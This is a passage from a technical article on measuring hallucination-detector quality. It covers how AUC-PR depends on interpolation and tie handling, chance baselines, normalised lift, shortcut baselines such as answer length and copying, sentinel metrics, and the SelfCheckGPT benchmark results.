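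Another solution is to average over every possible order of the tied texts. McSherry and Najork (2008), in *Computing Information Retrieval Performance Measures Efficiently in the Presence of Tied Scores*, derived a formula that gives this average without listing the orders. At each position in a tied group, it multiplies the chance that the text there is positive by the expected precision at that position if it is positive. In the example, the result is 0.79. McSherry and Najork worked on web search, where a feature such as the number of links to a page produces many ties. They found that ordering tied results arbitrarily could change which features looked best. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) also calculates an expected AP over tied groups, for search models that use low-precision arithmetic.

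The better solution depends on how people will use the evaluator. Grouping suits a detector that flags everything above a threshold, because such a detector must flag all the tied texts or none. Averaging suits a reviewer who works down the list and takes tied texts in random order. Leaving ties in the order of the data file has no such justification, and it is especially harmful if the file lists all the hallucinated texts first.

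### Evaluators that answer only yes or no

Ties are most extreme when an evaluator returns only 0 or 1. Such an evaluator has one nontrivial operating point, with precision P and recall R. The only other threshold flags every text, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence, π.

AP is then the sum of two rectangles. One has width R and height P, and the other has width 1 − R and height π:

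AP = PR + π(1 − R)

The trapezoid rule, started at a precision of 1, draws one line from there down to P and another from P to π:

trapezoid area = R(1 + P)/2 + (1 − R)(P + π)/2

For example, if 270 of 1,000 texts are hallucinated, π is 0.27. If an evaluator flags 225 texts and 135 of those are hallucinated, its precision is 0.60 and its recall is 0.50. Its AP is 0.30 + 0.135, or 0.435. The trapezoid area is 0.40 + 0.2175, or about 0.618.

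A constant evaluator, which flags every text, has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, or 0.27, so its AP is also 0.27. Its trapezoid area is (1 + π)/2, or 0.635. Under the trapezoid rule, it therefore scores higher than the previous evaluator, whose flags are correct more than twice as often.

The table adds the curved interpolation of Davis and Goadrich, and GPT-5-mini's verdicts on the 300 Llama answers from Valjakka and colleagues.

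| Evaluator | Prevalence | AP | Curved interpolation | Trapezoid rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision 0.60, recall 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.435 | 0.479 | 0.618 |
| Constant | 0.27 | 0.270 | 0.270 | 0.635 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.45 | 0.814 | 0.839 | 0.898 |
| Constant | 0.45 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.723 |

Most of the excess in the trapezoid column comes from the line that starts at a precision of 1. No threshold gives the evaluator in the top row a precision above 0.60, yet the line passes through every value from 1 down to 0.60. The curved interpolation keeps precision at 0.60 from the start, because a random subset of the flagged texts would have the same precision on average.

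AP also cannot distinguish between evaluators when every text in a dataset has the same label. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* notes that AP is undefined if the dataset contains no hallucinations, and is 1 for any evaluator if every text is hallucinated.

Song and Lee (2026), in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, found the same problem in practice. They asked models that read images and video whether a scene was abnormal, then scored each model's output twice, once using only the yes-or-no answer and once using the probability the model assigned to "yes". The results below are for Qwen3-VL-8B on XD-Violence, a set of videos in which 22.7% of the frames are abnormal.

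| Score | AP | Trapezoid rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50.66% | 74.06% |
| Probability of "yes" | 70.25% | 70.63% |

The probabilities score far higher by AP, but the yes-or-no answers score higher by the trapezoid rule. The yes-or-no answers had a precision of 52.23%, and no threshold could raise it to the 74.06% given by the trapezoid rule. With a recall of about 95%, the two formulas above reproduce both yes-or-no figures. When results were averaged over four models, the trapezoid rule also reversed the comparison for six of the seven answer scales on XD-Violence and for four of the seven on another video dataset.

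These experiments concern video, but the same choice arises with an LLM judge that answers yes or no about hallucination. Using the probability of "yes" as the score removes most ties and keeps information about order that the answer alone discards. In the tests on XD-Violence, it raised the four models' average AP from 49.44% to 68.98%. Some commercial models don't provide these probabilities, and asking for a finer grade is only a partial substitute. When Song and Lee let the models choose among 91 grades, the models used an average of only 13.5 of them on the other video dataset. When the question was repeated and the answers averaged, the results got closer to those with probabilities as the number of repeats grew.

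For hard labels, researchers can also avoid the problem by replacing AUC-PR with another metric, as Kulkarni and colleagues did with weighted F1.

### Why software packages disagree

A researcher who calls a function named "AUC-PR" may not know which of these rules it applies. In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) examined ten tools that they estimated had been used in more than 3,000 published studies. The tools joined the points in four ways: straight lines, AP's steps, and two versions of the curved interpolation. Some also started every curve at a precision of 1, left out part of the curve, or ordered tied items by their position in the input file. Most of the tools gave identical AUROC values, so the disagreement was specific to precision-recall curves.

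Chen and colleagues then ran the tools on biological and medical data. In one test, a yes-or-no classifier picked out a type of immune cell among 836,148 blood cells. The ten tools returned six different areas for this classifier, from 0.416 to 0.684. AP generally gave the lowest values and straight-line interpolation the highest, as expected from the formulas for hard labels.

Rankings also changed with the tool. In a competition to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams came first, tenth or last, depending on the tool and its settings. Across the teams, the areas computed by two of the tools, PerfMeas and MLeval, had a Pearson correlation of -0.76. In another competition, on gene regulation, one classifier ranked second of 29 with PerfMeas and twenty-fifth with MLeval.

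The largest conflicts between tools involve unusual errors as well as legitimate differences in method. PerfMeas breaks ties by input order, and Chen and colleagues had listed all the true cases first in the pregnancy data, which is the most favourable order possible. MLeval uses straight lines and can omit part of the curve. In the gene-regulation competition, results from tools that used AP or curved interpolation largely agreed. The choice between those two methods is therefore unlikely to matter much for an evaluator with few ties, but using either of them instead of straight lines through tied scores may determine the result.

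Scikit-learn's function *average_precision_score* computes AP with tied texts grouped together. The trapezoid area comes from passing the output of *precision_recall_curve* to *auc*, which applies the trapezoid rule to whatever points it receives. These always include a point with recall 0 and precision 1, which *precision_recall_curve* adds. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the trapezoid rule can be too optimistic. For the evaluator with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.50, AP is 0.435 and the trapezoid area is 0.618.

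Older scikit-learn results need extra care because *average_precision_score* used linear interpolation before version 0.19. Dingwall argued for the change in *Stepping away from linear interpolation*, saying that linear interpolation systematically favoured models with few distinct scores when negatives outnumbered positives. Current tools still differ. LM-Polygraph's "pr-auc" is scikit-learn's AP, while the statistics program described in MedCalc's *Precision–Recall Curves* uses the curved interpolation of Davis and Goadrich.

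Chen and colleagues advise researchers to avoid joining points on the curve with straight lines, to name the tool, its version and its method, and where possible to report results from two tools that use different methods. For a yes-or-no evaluator, a simpler way to identify the method is to put the paper's precision, recall and prevalence, if it gives them, into both formulas and see which result matches the published area.

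## What would an evaluator that knows nothing score?

An AUC-PR of 0.70 can be a good result or worse than guessing, because the AUC-PR expected from guessing depends mainly on the prevalence. The r and AUROC expected from guessing are the same on every dataset.

If an evaluator assigns scores at random, the gap between the mean scores of hallucinated and sound texts averages zero, and so does r. In a pair of one hallucinated and one sound text, either is equally likely to have the higher score, so AUROC averages 0.5. The texts above any threshold are a random sample of the dataset, so the expected share of hallucinated texts among them is π, the same as in the whole dataset. The precision-recall curve is therefore, on average, a flat line at height π, and the area under it is π. Random scoring gives an AUC-PR of about 0.05 where 5% of the texts are hallucinated and about 0.83 where 83% are.

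### The exact value in small samples

Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, showed that prevalence only approximates the expected average precision (AP) of a random ranking. With five texts, two of them positive, there are ten equally likely arrangements. AP is 1.00 if the positives rank first and second, and 0.33 if they rank fourth and fifth. The mean over all ten is 0.593, although the prevalence is 0.40.

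The difference arises because AP counts precision only at the ranks where a positive text appears, and that text itself raises the precision there. The effect is largest at rank 1, where a positive text always gives a precision of 1.

Listing every arrangement quickly becomes impossible, since 100 texts with ten positives can be arranged in more than 17 trillion ways. Bestgen's procedure instead calculates the probability of each positive landing at each rank. To find the probability that the i-th positive is at rank n, it takes the chance that the top n texts include exactly i positives, given by the hypergeometric distribution, and multiplies it by i/n, the chance that the last of those n texts is positive. Multiplying this probability by the precision at that rank, also i/n, gives one contribution to the total.

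| Positive | Rank | Probability | Precision | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.400 |
| 1st | 2 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| 1st | 3 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.067 |
| 1st | 4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 2nd | 2 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| 2nd | 3 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.133 |
| 2nd | 4 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| 2nd | 5 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.160 |

The contributions add up to 1.185, and dividing by the two positives gives 0.593. For 100 texts with ten positives, the procedure needs 910 probabilities.

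There is also a closed formula. Take a positive text at rank i in a list of N texts with R positives. The other R − 1 positives are spread at random over the other N − 1 places, so the i − 1 places above it hold (i − 1)(R − 1)/(N − 1) of them on average. Adding the text itself and dividing by i gives the expected precision at that rank. A positive text is equally likely to have any rank, so averaging over all N ranks gives

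expected AP = (R − 1)/(N − 1) + (N − R) × H_N / (N(N − 1))

where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2026), in *Average precision at cutoff k under random rankings*, prove a more general version for lists that stop at a cutoff, which reduces to this one when the cutoff is the end of the list. In Bestgen's example, H_5 is 2.283, and the formula gives 1/4 + 3 × 2.283/20, or 0.593.

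Subtracting the prevalence leaves a gap of (1 − π)(H_N − 1)/(N − 1). This gap is always positive and shrinks as the number of texts or the prevalence grows.

| Texts | Expected AP at 10% prevalence | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.293 | 0.371 | 0.607 |
| 50 | 0.164 | 0.257 | 0.536 |
| 100 | 0.138 | 0.234 | 0.521 |
| 600 | 0.109 | 0.208 | 0.505 |

With at least 600 texts, chance-level AP differs from prevalence by less than 0.01 at any prevalence, and Bestgen recommends simply stating that prevalence is an excellent approximation. This count applies to each ranked list, so if a study calculates AP separately for each ten-sentence passage and then averages, the chance level at a prevalence of 20% is 0.371, even if the study covers a thousand passages.

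A constant evaluator gives every text the same score, so its chance-level AP depends on how the software handles ties. AP is exactly π if the software treats the tied texts as a single step, and equals Bestgen's value if the software averages over all possible orders.

The ten-sentence ranking used to explain AP, with hallucinated sentences at ranks 1, 3 and 6, has an AP of 0.72. Its chance level is 0.45, which is higher than the proportion of hallucinated sentences, 0.30. With "factual" as the positive class, the AP is 0.92 and the chance level is 0.76. If the scores are not reversed for the factual class, the AP falls to 0.59, and comparing this with the chance level makes the mistake easy to spot.

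### How far chance scores spread

A random evaluator rarely scores exactly its expected value, so a result above the baseline may still be luck. In Bestgen's example, the standard deviation of AP over the ten arrangements is 0.21. The variance formula of Manzhos and colleagues gives the standard deviation for longer lists. With 100 texts and 20 positives, chance scores have a mean of 0.234 and a standard deviation of 0.05. With 1,000 texts and 200 positives, the mean is 0.205 and the standard deviation is 0.014. For Pearson's r, the standard deviation under random ordering is 1/√(N − 1), which is 0.10 for 100 texts and 0.03 for 1,000.

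Lopes and Bontempi (2014), in *On the Null Distribution of the Precision and Recall Curve*, derived the mean and variance of the area under the curve that guessing would produce, for different ways of joining the points. They approximated the whole distribution of that area with a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. This makes it possible to calculate without simulation a p-value, the probability that guessing would do at least as well as the evaluator.

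A label-shuffling test gets the same probability by brute force and works for any agreement measure:

1. Calculate the measure from the evaluator's scores and the human labels.
2. Keep the scores fixed, redistribute the labels among the texts at random, and calculate the measure again.
3. Repeat step 2 several thousand times.
4. Count the shuffles that match or beat the original result, add one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one.

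For very short lists, one can check every arrangement instead. Three hallucinated sentences among ten can occupy 120 sets of ranks, and 11 of these give an AP of at least 0.72. The p-value is 11/120, or 0.09, so even a ranking with an AP of 0.72 could easily be luck.

Shuffling doesn't change the prevalence, the ties or the software's method of computing the area. This is useful when that method inflates the area, as the trapezoid rule does for a constant evaluator, because the shuffled results are inflated too.

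The test assumes that any text could have received any label. Sentences from the same passage often break this assumption, because hallucinations tend to cluster in some passages. Shuffling labels across passages breaks up the clusters and can make the range of chance scores too narrow. Shuffling only within each passage avoids this problem, but it tests only whether the evaluator can tell sentences in the same passage apart.

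An evaluator can also beat chance and still have little practical use. An AP of 0.24 on 1,000 texts, 200 of them positive, is one example, since it is more than two standard deviations above the chance mean.

### Normalised lift

Normalised lift shows how much of the distance between chance and perfection an evaluator has covered:

normalised lift = (AUC-PR − random baseline) / (1 − random baseline)

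The lift is 0 for a result at chance level, 1 for a perfect ranking and negative for a result below chance. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement between annotators for chance in the same way. An AUC-PR of 0.60 with a baseline of 0.10 is a larger improvement over guessing than an AUC-PR of 0.90 with a baseline of 0.85, because the lift is 0.56 in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

The correction fixes the two ends of the scale, but values between them aren't always comparable. For the ten-sentence ranking, lift is 0.49 with "hallucinated" as the positive class and 0.68 with "factual", although the order is the same. If the scores are mistakenly left unreversed, lift is -0.72. Lift is also unstable when the baseline is close to 1. At a baseline of 0.95, a change of 0.01 in AUC-PR changes lift by 0.20.

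### Constant answers on the Begin benchmark

Kulkarni and colleagues give 0.50 as the random AUC-PR for all the datasets in their comparison. This is right for HaluEval, which they sampled to contain equal numbers of hallucinated and sound responses, but wrong for Begin, a benchmark of chatbot replies that are supposed to rely on a given piece of knowledge. None of Begin's three parts (CMU, TC and WoW, named after the dialogue collections they draw on) is balanced in the published results.

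The prevalence of hallucination in each part follows from the results for one evaluator, UniEval's consistency scorer. With the threshold Kulkarni and colleagues chose, it labelled 2,949 of the 2,950 responses in Begin CMU as hallucinated and had a weighted recall of 0.83. Weighted recall averages the recall of the two classes in proportion to their size, so it equals accuracy, the share of correct labels. An evaluator that labels every response as hallucinated is correct only on the hallucinated ones, so about 83% of the responses must be hallucinated. The same reasoning gives about 82% for Begin TC and 61% for Begin WoW.

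The random AUC-PR on Begin CMU is therefore about 0.83 if the positive class is "hallucinated" and about 0.17 if it is "factual". The four evaluators with continuous scores got between 0.65 and 0.73, which is well below chance in the first case and well above it in the second. Compared with a baseline of 0.50, they would look moderately good in both cases.

Kulkarni and colleagues don't name the positive class for their AUC-PR values, but their other results suggest it was "hallucinated". If the consistency scorer's 0.65 measured how well it ranked factual responses, where guessing would score 0.17, some threshold would have given a weighted F1 of at least 0.8. Yet they chose thresholds to maximise weighted F1 and report 0.75 for this scorer, obtained by flagging almost every response as hallucinated. If "hallucinated" was the positive class, all four evaluators did worse than guessing on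 Begin CMU. With 2,950 responses, chance can't explain a gap that large. The score scale could have been reversed, or the evaluators could really give hallucinated responses better scores.

For evaluators that answer yes or no, the paper uses weighted F1 and gives a random baseline of 0.50 to 0.56. Those values match an evaluator that flips a fair coin for each response. But a coin is a weak opponent on unbalanced data. Flagging 83% of the Begin CMU responses at random would earn 0.72, and flagging all of them earns 0.75. The general formula for a constant "hallucinated" answer is

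weighted F1 = 2π² / (1 + π)

because the hallucinated class has an F1 of 2π/(1 + π) and a weight of π, while the factual class has an F1 of 0. The table compares this value with the results for Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue data, and for the GPT-4 judge.

| Dataset | Share hallucinated | Always "hallucinated" | Critic | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin CMU | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
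| Begin TC | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Begin WoW | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| HaluEval dialogue | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| HaluEval question answering | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

On Begin CMU, Critic scores 0.77, well above the baseline of 0.56 but only 0.02 above the constant answer. On Begin TC, Critic scores the same as the constant answer because it flagged 3,704 of the 3,805 responses. The evidence that Critic can detect hallucinations in dialogue comes almost entirely from Begin WoW.

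GPT-4 scored below the constant answer on Begin TC, but its verdicts were still informative. It flagged 1,993 responses and had a weighted recall of 0.67. Combined with the prevalence, these figures imply that about 97% of its flags were correct and that it left roughly 90% of the factual responses unflagged. The correlation between its verdicts and the labels is about 0.40, whereas a constant answer does not distinguish hallucinated responses from factual ones. GPT-4 had the lower weighted F1 because it missed nearly 40% of the hallucinated responses, and the hallucinated class has 82% of the weight. An evaluator's score can therefore fall below a constant answer's partly because of the measure used.

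Kulkarni and colleagues did notice the near-constant evaluators. They call the consistency scorer the most unreliable of the group and warn that, on skewed data, its verdicts overlap with those of better evaluators and give a false impression of success. Their overall preference for GPT-4 also holds against the better baseline. Always answering "hallucinated" averages 0.52 across the five datasets, compared with 0.67 for Critic and 0.74 for GPT-4.

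### Response length

Random and constant evaluators ignore the text. A baseline that is harder to beat uses an easily measured feature that requires no understanding, such as the length of the response. *The Illusion of Progress* tested this kind of baseline on three question-answering datasets, with answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with a reference and labelled it correct or hallucinated, so the results measure agreement with an LLM judge and not directly with people.

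The researchers compared established detectors with three length baselines. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers to one question differ in meaning, and Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal representations differ across those answers. The values below are AUROC averaged over the three datasets, for models given five example answers before each question.

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
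|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length over ten answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

For Mistral, Eigenscore's AUROC of 0.694 is well above the chance level of 0.5 but almost the same as the 0.693 from counting the words in a single answer. Word count also does better than perplexity. Semantic entropy beats the best of the three length baselines by 0.02 for both models.

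Length predicts hallucination because hallucinated answers in these datasets tend to be longer. The paper suggests that a model that makes an error adds more text to keep its answer coherent, and that early errors lead to later ones. Some detectors may be measuring length indirectly. Eigenscore had a Pearson correlation with answer length of 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. A detector with such a high correlation may still use other information, but it should be tested on answers of similar length to check.

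The advantage of length is much greater when the labels themselves depend on it. Many studies of hallucination detectors label an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, falls below 0.3, instead of using human labels or an LLM judge. ROUGE-L combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference, in order, with the share of the reference's words that match the answer. If the reference is one word and an L-word answer contains it, the score is 2/(L + 1). That is 0.33 for a five-word answer and 0.29 for a six-word answer, so every answer of six words or more counts as hallucinated, even if it is right. In one example from the paper, the reference is "1813" and the reply is that Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and that it came out in 1813.

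For example, when Mistral answered NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, without example answers to imitate, it wrote longer replies. ROUGE-L labelled 92% of them as hallucinated, while GPT-4o-mini labelled 61%. The table gives AUROC under both sets of labels.

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
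| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

With ROUGE-L labels, length beats every other detector in the study and semantic entropy comes last of these four, but with GPT-4o-mini labels, semantic entropy comes first. Researchers who used only ROUGE-L could have reported Eigenscore's AUROC of 0.87 as a success without noticing that a word count scored 0.93.

The researchers also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without adding information. On NQ-Open, four repetitions raised the AUROC measured against ROUGE-L labels from 0.852 to 0.964. To check which labels were closer to human judgement, three annotators assessed 200 answers. Agreement with the annotators was 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The researchers had picked answers on which the two methods conflicted, so these figures exaggerate the difference a random sample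 would show.

### Copied words

In summarisation, the corresponding shortcut is copying. A summary that lifts long passages from the article is unlikely to contradict it, so an evaluator can appear accurate by rewarding copied text. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) tested this with two simple measures: coverage, the share of a summary's words that also occur in the article, and density, which is based on the average length of the copied passages.

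They compared these measures with FactCC and DAE, two models trained to judge whether an article supports its summary, using human faithfulness ratings for 16 summarisation systems. Density correlated with the ratings about as well as DAE did and significantly better than FactCC. Both trained models also correlated more strongly with density than with the human ratings. DAE's Spearman correlation was 0.76 with density and 0.38 with the ratings, while FactCC's was 0.59 with density and 0.36 with the ratings.

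Faithful summaries in this dataset do copy more, so this result doesn't show whether the trained models rely on copying or whether their scores merely correlate with it. Durmus and colleagues therefore looked at systems where copying is not informative. They counted how often each measure picked the more faithful of two systems, first for all pairs and then only for pairs of systems that were faithful but copied little.

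| Measure | All pairs of systems | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| Metric trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. Both trained models did worse than that among the systems that copy little, which included the best ones at the time. The last row shows a metric that Durmus and colleagues trained with a penalty for learning features that predict density. It did better in both columns, so the texts contained information for a better judgement that the other two models didn't use.

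The shortcut also works beyond summaries. For chatbot replies based on Wikipedia articles, both coverage and density correlated with human labels significantly better than the two trained evaluators tested did. For the general quality of chatbot replies, a simple combination of length and perplexity beat every trained metric on one of three datasets and came close to the best of them on another. Durmus and colleagues propose that researchers agree on a standard set of such shortcuts and report them alongside every new metric.

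### Evaluators that cannot see the source

Whether a response is faithful depends on its source, so an evaluator without the source should do badly. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti et al., 2024) turns this idea into a systematic check for machine translation, using three "sentinel metrics" trained to predict human quality ratings from incomplete information. The first receives only the translation, so it can judge fluency but not whether the meaning is right. The second receives only the source sentence and the third only a human reference translation, so neither has access to the text it is scoring.

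Perrella and colleagues added the sentinels to the 2023 metrics competition at WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation. The translation-only sentinel came tenth overall, with an average agreement of 0.626. COMET and BLEURT-20, two widely used metrics that compare the translation with a reference, both got 0.622. A random baseline got 0.463, because the average combines correlations with ranking accuracy, which is well above zero even for random scores.

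The source-only sentinel did even better on the Chinese-to-English part of the test, where it ranked fourth by Pearson correlation, ahead of COMET. It could do so because most systems translate difficult sentences badly. A metric that detects difficult sentences can therefore predict low ratings without access to any translation.

The ranking changes when researchers calculate the correlation separately for each source sentence and then average the results. The source-only sentinel gives all translations of a sentence the same score, so it cannot rank them. The table shows the metrics' ranks for Chinese to English. Metrics that do not differ significantly share a rank.

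| Metric | All translations together | Grouped by source sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Translation-only sentinel | 3 | 11 |
| Source-only sentinel | 4 | 14 |
| Reference-only sentinel | 5 | 14 |
| GEMBA-MQM, a GPT-4 judge | 7 | 1 |
| COMET | 9 | 4 |

The three sentinels beat the GPT-4 judge when all translations are pooled, but the judge ties for first place when translations are grouped by source sentence. Perrella and colleagues suggest that grouping helps the judge because it wasn't trained on human ratings, so it is less likely to have learned the same shortcuts as the sentinels. However, grouping no longer tests whether a metric can tell good translations from bad ones across different sentences.

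Later work uses sentinels to test the agreement measures themselves. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) argues that, since nobody knows the true ranking of metrics, a good agreement measure should at least put the sentinels near the bottom. Under three of the four measures it compares, the source-only and reference-only sentinels tie for 25th place. Under the fourth, they come 13th and 15th. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers of the 2025 WMT competition included the translation-only and source-only sentinels among their official baselines, and used a second set of human ratings as a comparison at the high end of the scale.

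An evaluator can also receive the source and barely use it, scoring translations mostly by how well they match the reference. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) tested this in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* by replacing either the source or the reference of good translations with an unrelated sentence. For German to English, COMET's average score was 0.89 with the correct inputs, 0.85 with the wrong source and 0.43 with the wrong reference. Across the language pairs, replacing the reference changed the score over ten times as much as replacing the source.

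Both checks also apply to hallucination evaluators. A classifier trained only on responses would show how much an evaluator can gain from style, and one trained only on questions would show how much it can gain from recognising difficult questions. Comparing answers to the same question would reduce the question-only classifier to chance, just as grouping does for the source-only sentinel. The swap test requires no training. If a faithfulness evaluator gives a response nearly the same score after a researcher replaces its source document with an unrelated one, its scores measure something other than faithfulness, however well they agree with the human labels.

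## Why can the two measures rank the same evaluators differently?

Suppose two evaluators, A and B, score the same eight sentences, two of which are hallucinated.

| Evaluator | Scores of the hallucinated sentences | Scores of the sound sentences | AP | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 and 0.11 | 0.10 for all six | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.85 for one, 0 for the other five | 0.83 | 0.74 |

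Evaluator A has the higher average precision (AP), but B has the higher Pearson correlation. A's AP is perfect because it ranks both hallucinated sentences above every sound one. B ranks a sound sentence second, between the two hallucinated ones, so its precision is 1 at the first hallucination and 2/3 at the second, giving an AP of 0.83.

Pearson's r depends instead on the gap between the two classes' mean scores, relative to the overall spread. For A, the means are 0.555 and 0.10, a gap of 1.53 standard deviations. For B, they are 0.85 and 0.14, a gap of 1.72 standard deviations. Multiplying each gap by the standard deviation of the labels, 0.433, gives an r of 0.66 for A and 0.74 for B.

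A's perfect ranking depends on a margin of 0.01. If its second hallucinated sentence scored 0.09 instead of 0.11, AP would fall from 1.00 to 0.63, while r would only fall from 0.66 to 0.65. At a threshold of 0.5, A finds one of the two hallucinations, while B finds both but raises one false alarm. A user who can set the threshold at 0.105 gets perfect results from A, so B's wider gaps are an advantage only if the threshold is hard to choose or the scores are noisy. Spearman's correlation removes the gaps by replacing the scores with ranks, and it ranks A (0.99) above B (0.72), as AP does.

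The measures can disagree even when the scores are evenly spaced, because AP gives extra weight to the top of the list. Suppose two more evaluators, C and D, each give the eight sentences scores from 8 down to 1. C ranks the hallucinated sentences 1st and 6th, and D ranks them 2nd and 4th. C has the higher AP, 0.67 against 0.50, because its top-ranked sentence is hallucinated. D has the higher r, 0.38 against 0.25, because with evenly spaced scores r depends only on the average rank of the hallucinated sentences, which is 3 for D and 3.5 for C. C is more useful to someone who checks only the top sentence, but D is more useful to someone who checks the top four, since it ranks both hallucinated sentences there.

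### The SelfCheckGPT study

Manakul and colleagues applied both measures to the same set of evaluators in 2023, and researchers still use their dataset. They were testing the idea that a language model's answers to a repeated question will agree if the model has learned the facts and conflict if it is making them up. Their method, SelfCheckGPT, therefore compares each sentence of a text with other texts that the model generated from the same prompt.

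The researchers chose 238 people from the longest fifth of the articles in WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies. They asked GPT-3, then one of OpenAI's leading models, to write a Wikipedia passage about each person, plus 20 more versions of each passage for comparison. Annotators graded the 1,908 sentences in the main passages and found 761 with major inaccuracies, 631 with minor ones and 516 that were accurate.

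SelfCheckGPT has five variants, which differ in how they compare a sentence with the 20 samples:

- BERTScore measures how similar the sentence is in meaning to the closest sentence in each sample.
- The question-answering variant generates multiple-choice questions and checks whether the passage and the samples lead to the same answers.
- The unigram variant counts words in the samples and scores a sentence by its rarest word.
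- The NLI variant estimates the probability that a sample contradicts the sentence.
- The prompt variant asks GPT-3.5 whether each sample supports the sentence, then averages the answers.

The study compared these variants with simpler evaluators that use token probabilities, on the assumption that a model is less certain when it hallucinates. One set used GPT-3's probabilities. Another used probabilities from LLaMA, an open model, because users of commercial models often can't see the model's own probabilities. Each set included the average negative log-probability of a sentence's tokens and the negative log-probability of its least likely token.

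All three sentence-level tests used AUC-PR. In the "non-factual" test, the positive class was any inaccurate sentence, 72.96% of the dataset. In the "factual" test, it was the accurate sentences, the other 27.04%. The harder "non-factual*" test excluded 32 passages in which every sentence had a major inaccuracy. Its positive class was the 485 sentences with major inaccuracies among the remaining 1,632, or 29.72%. Sentences with minor inaccuracies counted as negatives in this test but as positives in the first.

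For the passage-level test, the researchers averaged the sentence grades (0 for no inaccuracy, 0.5 for a minor one and 1 for a major one) and the evaluator's scores within each passage. They then correlated the two averages across the 238 passages.

The main results are below, on a scale of 100. The numbers in brackets are normalised lifts, the share of the distance from chance to a perfect score that each result covers.

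| Evaluator | Non-factual | Non-factual* | Factual | Pearson (passages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.96 | 29.72 | 27.04 | – |
| GPT-3, average token | 83.21 (0.38) | 38.89 (0.13) | 53.97 (0.37) | 57.04 |
| GPT-3, least likely token | 87.51 (0.54) | 35.88 (0.09) | 50.46 (0.32) | 57.83 |
| LLaMA, average token | 75.43 (0.09) | 30.32 (0.01) | 41.29 (0.20) | 21.72 |
| LLaMA, least likely token | 74.01 (0.04) | 27.14 (-0.04) | 31.08 (0.06) | -22.83 |
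| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 81.96 (0.33) | 45.96 (0.23) | 44.23 (0.24) | 58.18 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 84.26 (0.42) | 40.06 (0.15) | 48.14 (0.29) | 61.07 |
| SelfCheckGPT, unigram | 85.63 (0.47) | 41.04 (0.16) | 58.47 (0.43) | 64.71 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.50 (0.72) | 45.17 (0.22) | 66.08 (0.54) | 74.14 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 93.42 (0.76) | 53.19 (0.33) | 67.09 (0.55) | 78.32 |

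The prompt variant is best in every column, so the choice of measure doesn't affect which evaluator ranks first. Its scores of 93.42 on the non-factual test and 67.09 on the factual test are closer when measured by lift, at 0.76 and 0.55. Its lift on the non-factual* test is only 0.33.

Below the top two evaluators, the order depends on the column. BERTScore beats GPT-3's average token probability on the non-factual* test and on Pearson correlation, but loses on the other two tests. Its lead in correlation is only 1.14 points, too little to mean much with 238 passages. The reversal is clearer for GPT-3's least likely token, which beats the unigram variant by 1.88 points on the non-factual test but trails it by 6.88 points on Pearson correlation.

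Changing the positive class can also reverse the order of two evaluators. Scoring sentences by GPT-3's least likely token gives a result 4.30 points higher than using its average token on the non-factual test, but 3.51 points lower on the factual test, although neither evaluator's ranking of the sentences changes. The non-factual test gives most weight to the sentences with the highest hallucination scores, while the factual test gives most weight to those with the lowest.

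LLaMA's least likely token scores slightly above chance on both main sentence tests, but its passage-level correlation is -22.83, meaning that passages with more hallucination tended to get lower hallucination scores. If the sentences were independent, chance results on the two main tests would have a standard deviation of about one point. The non-factual result is 1.05 points above chance, which could easily be luck. The factual result is harder to attribute to luck because it is about four standard deviations above chance.

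### From sentences to passages

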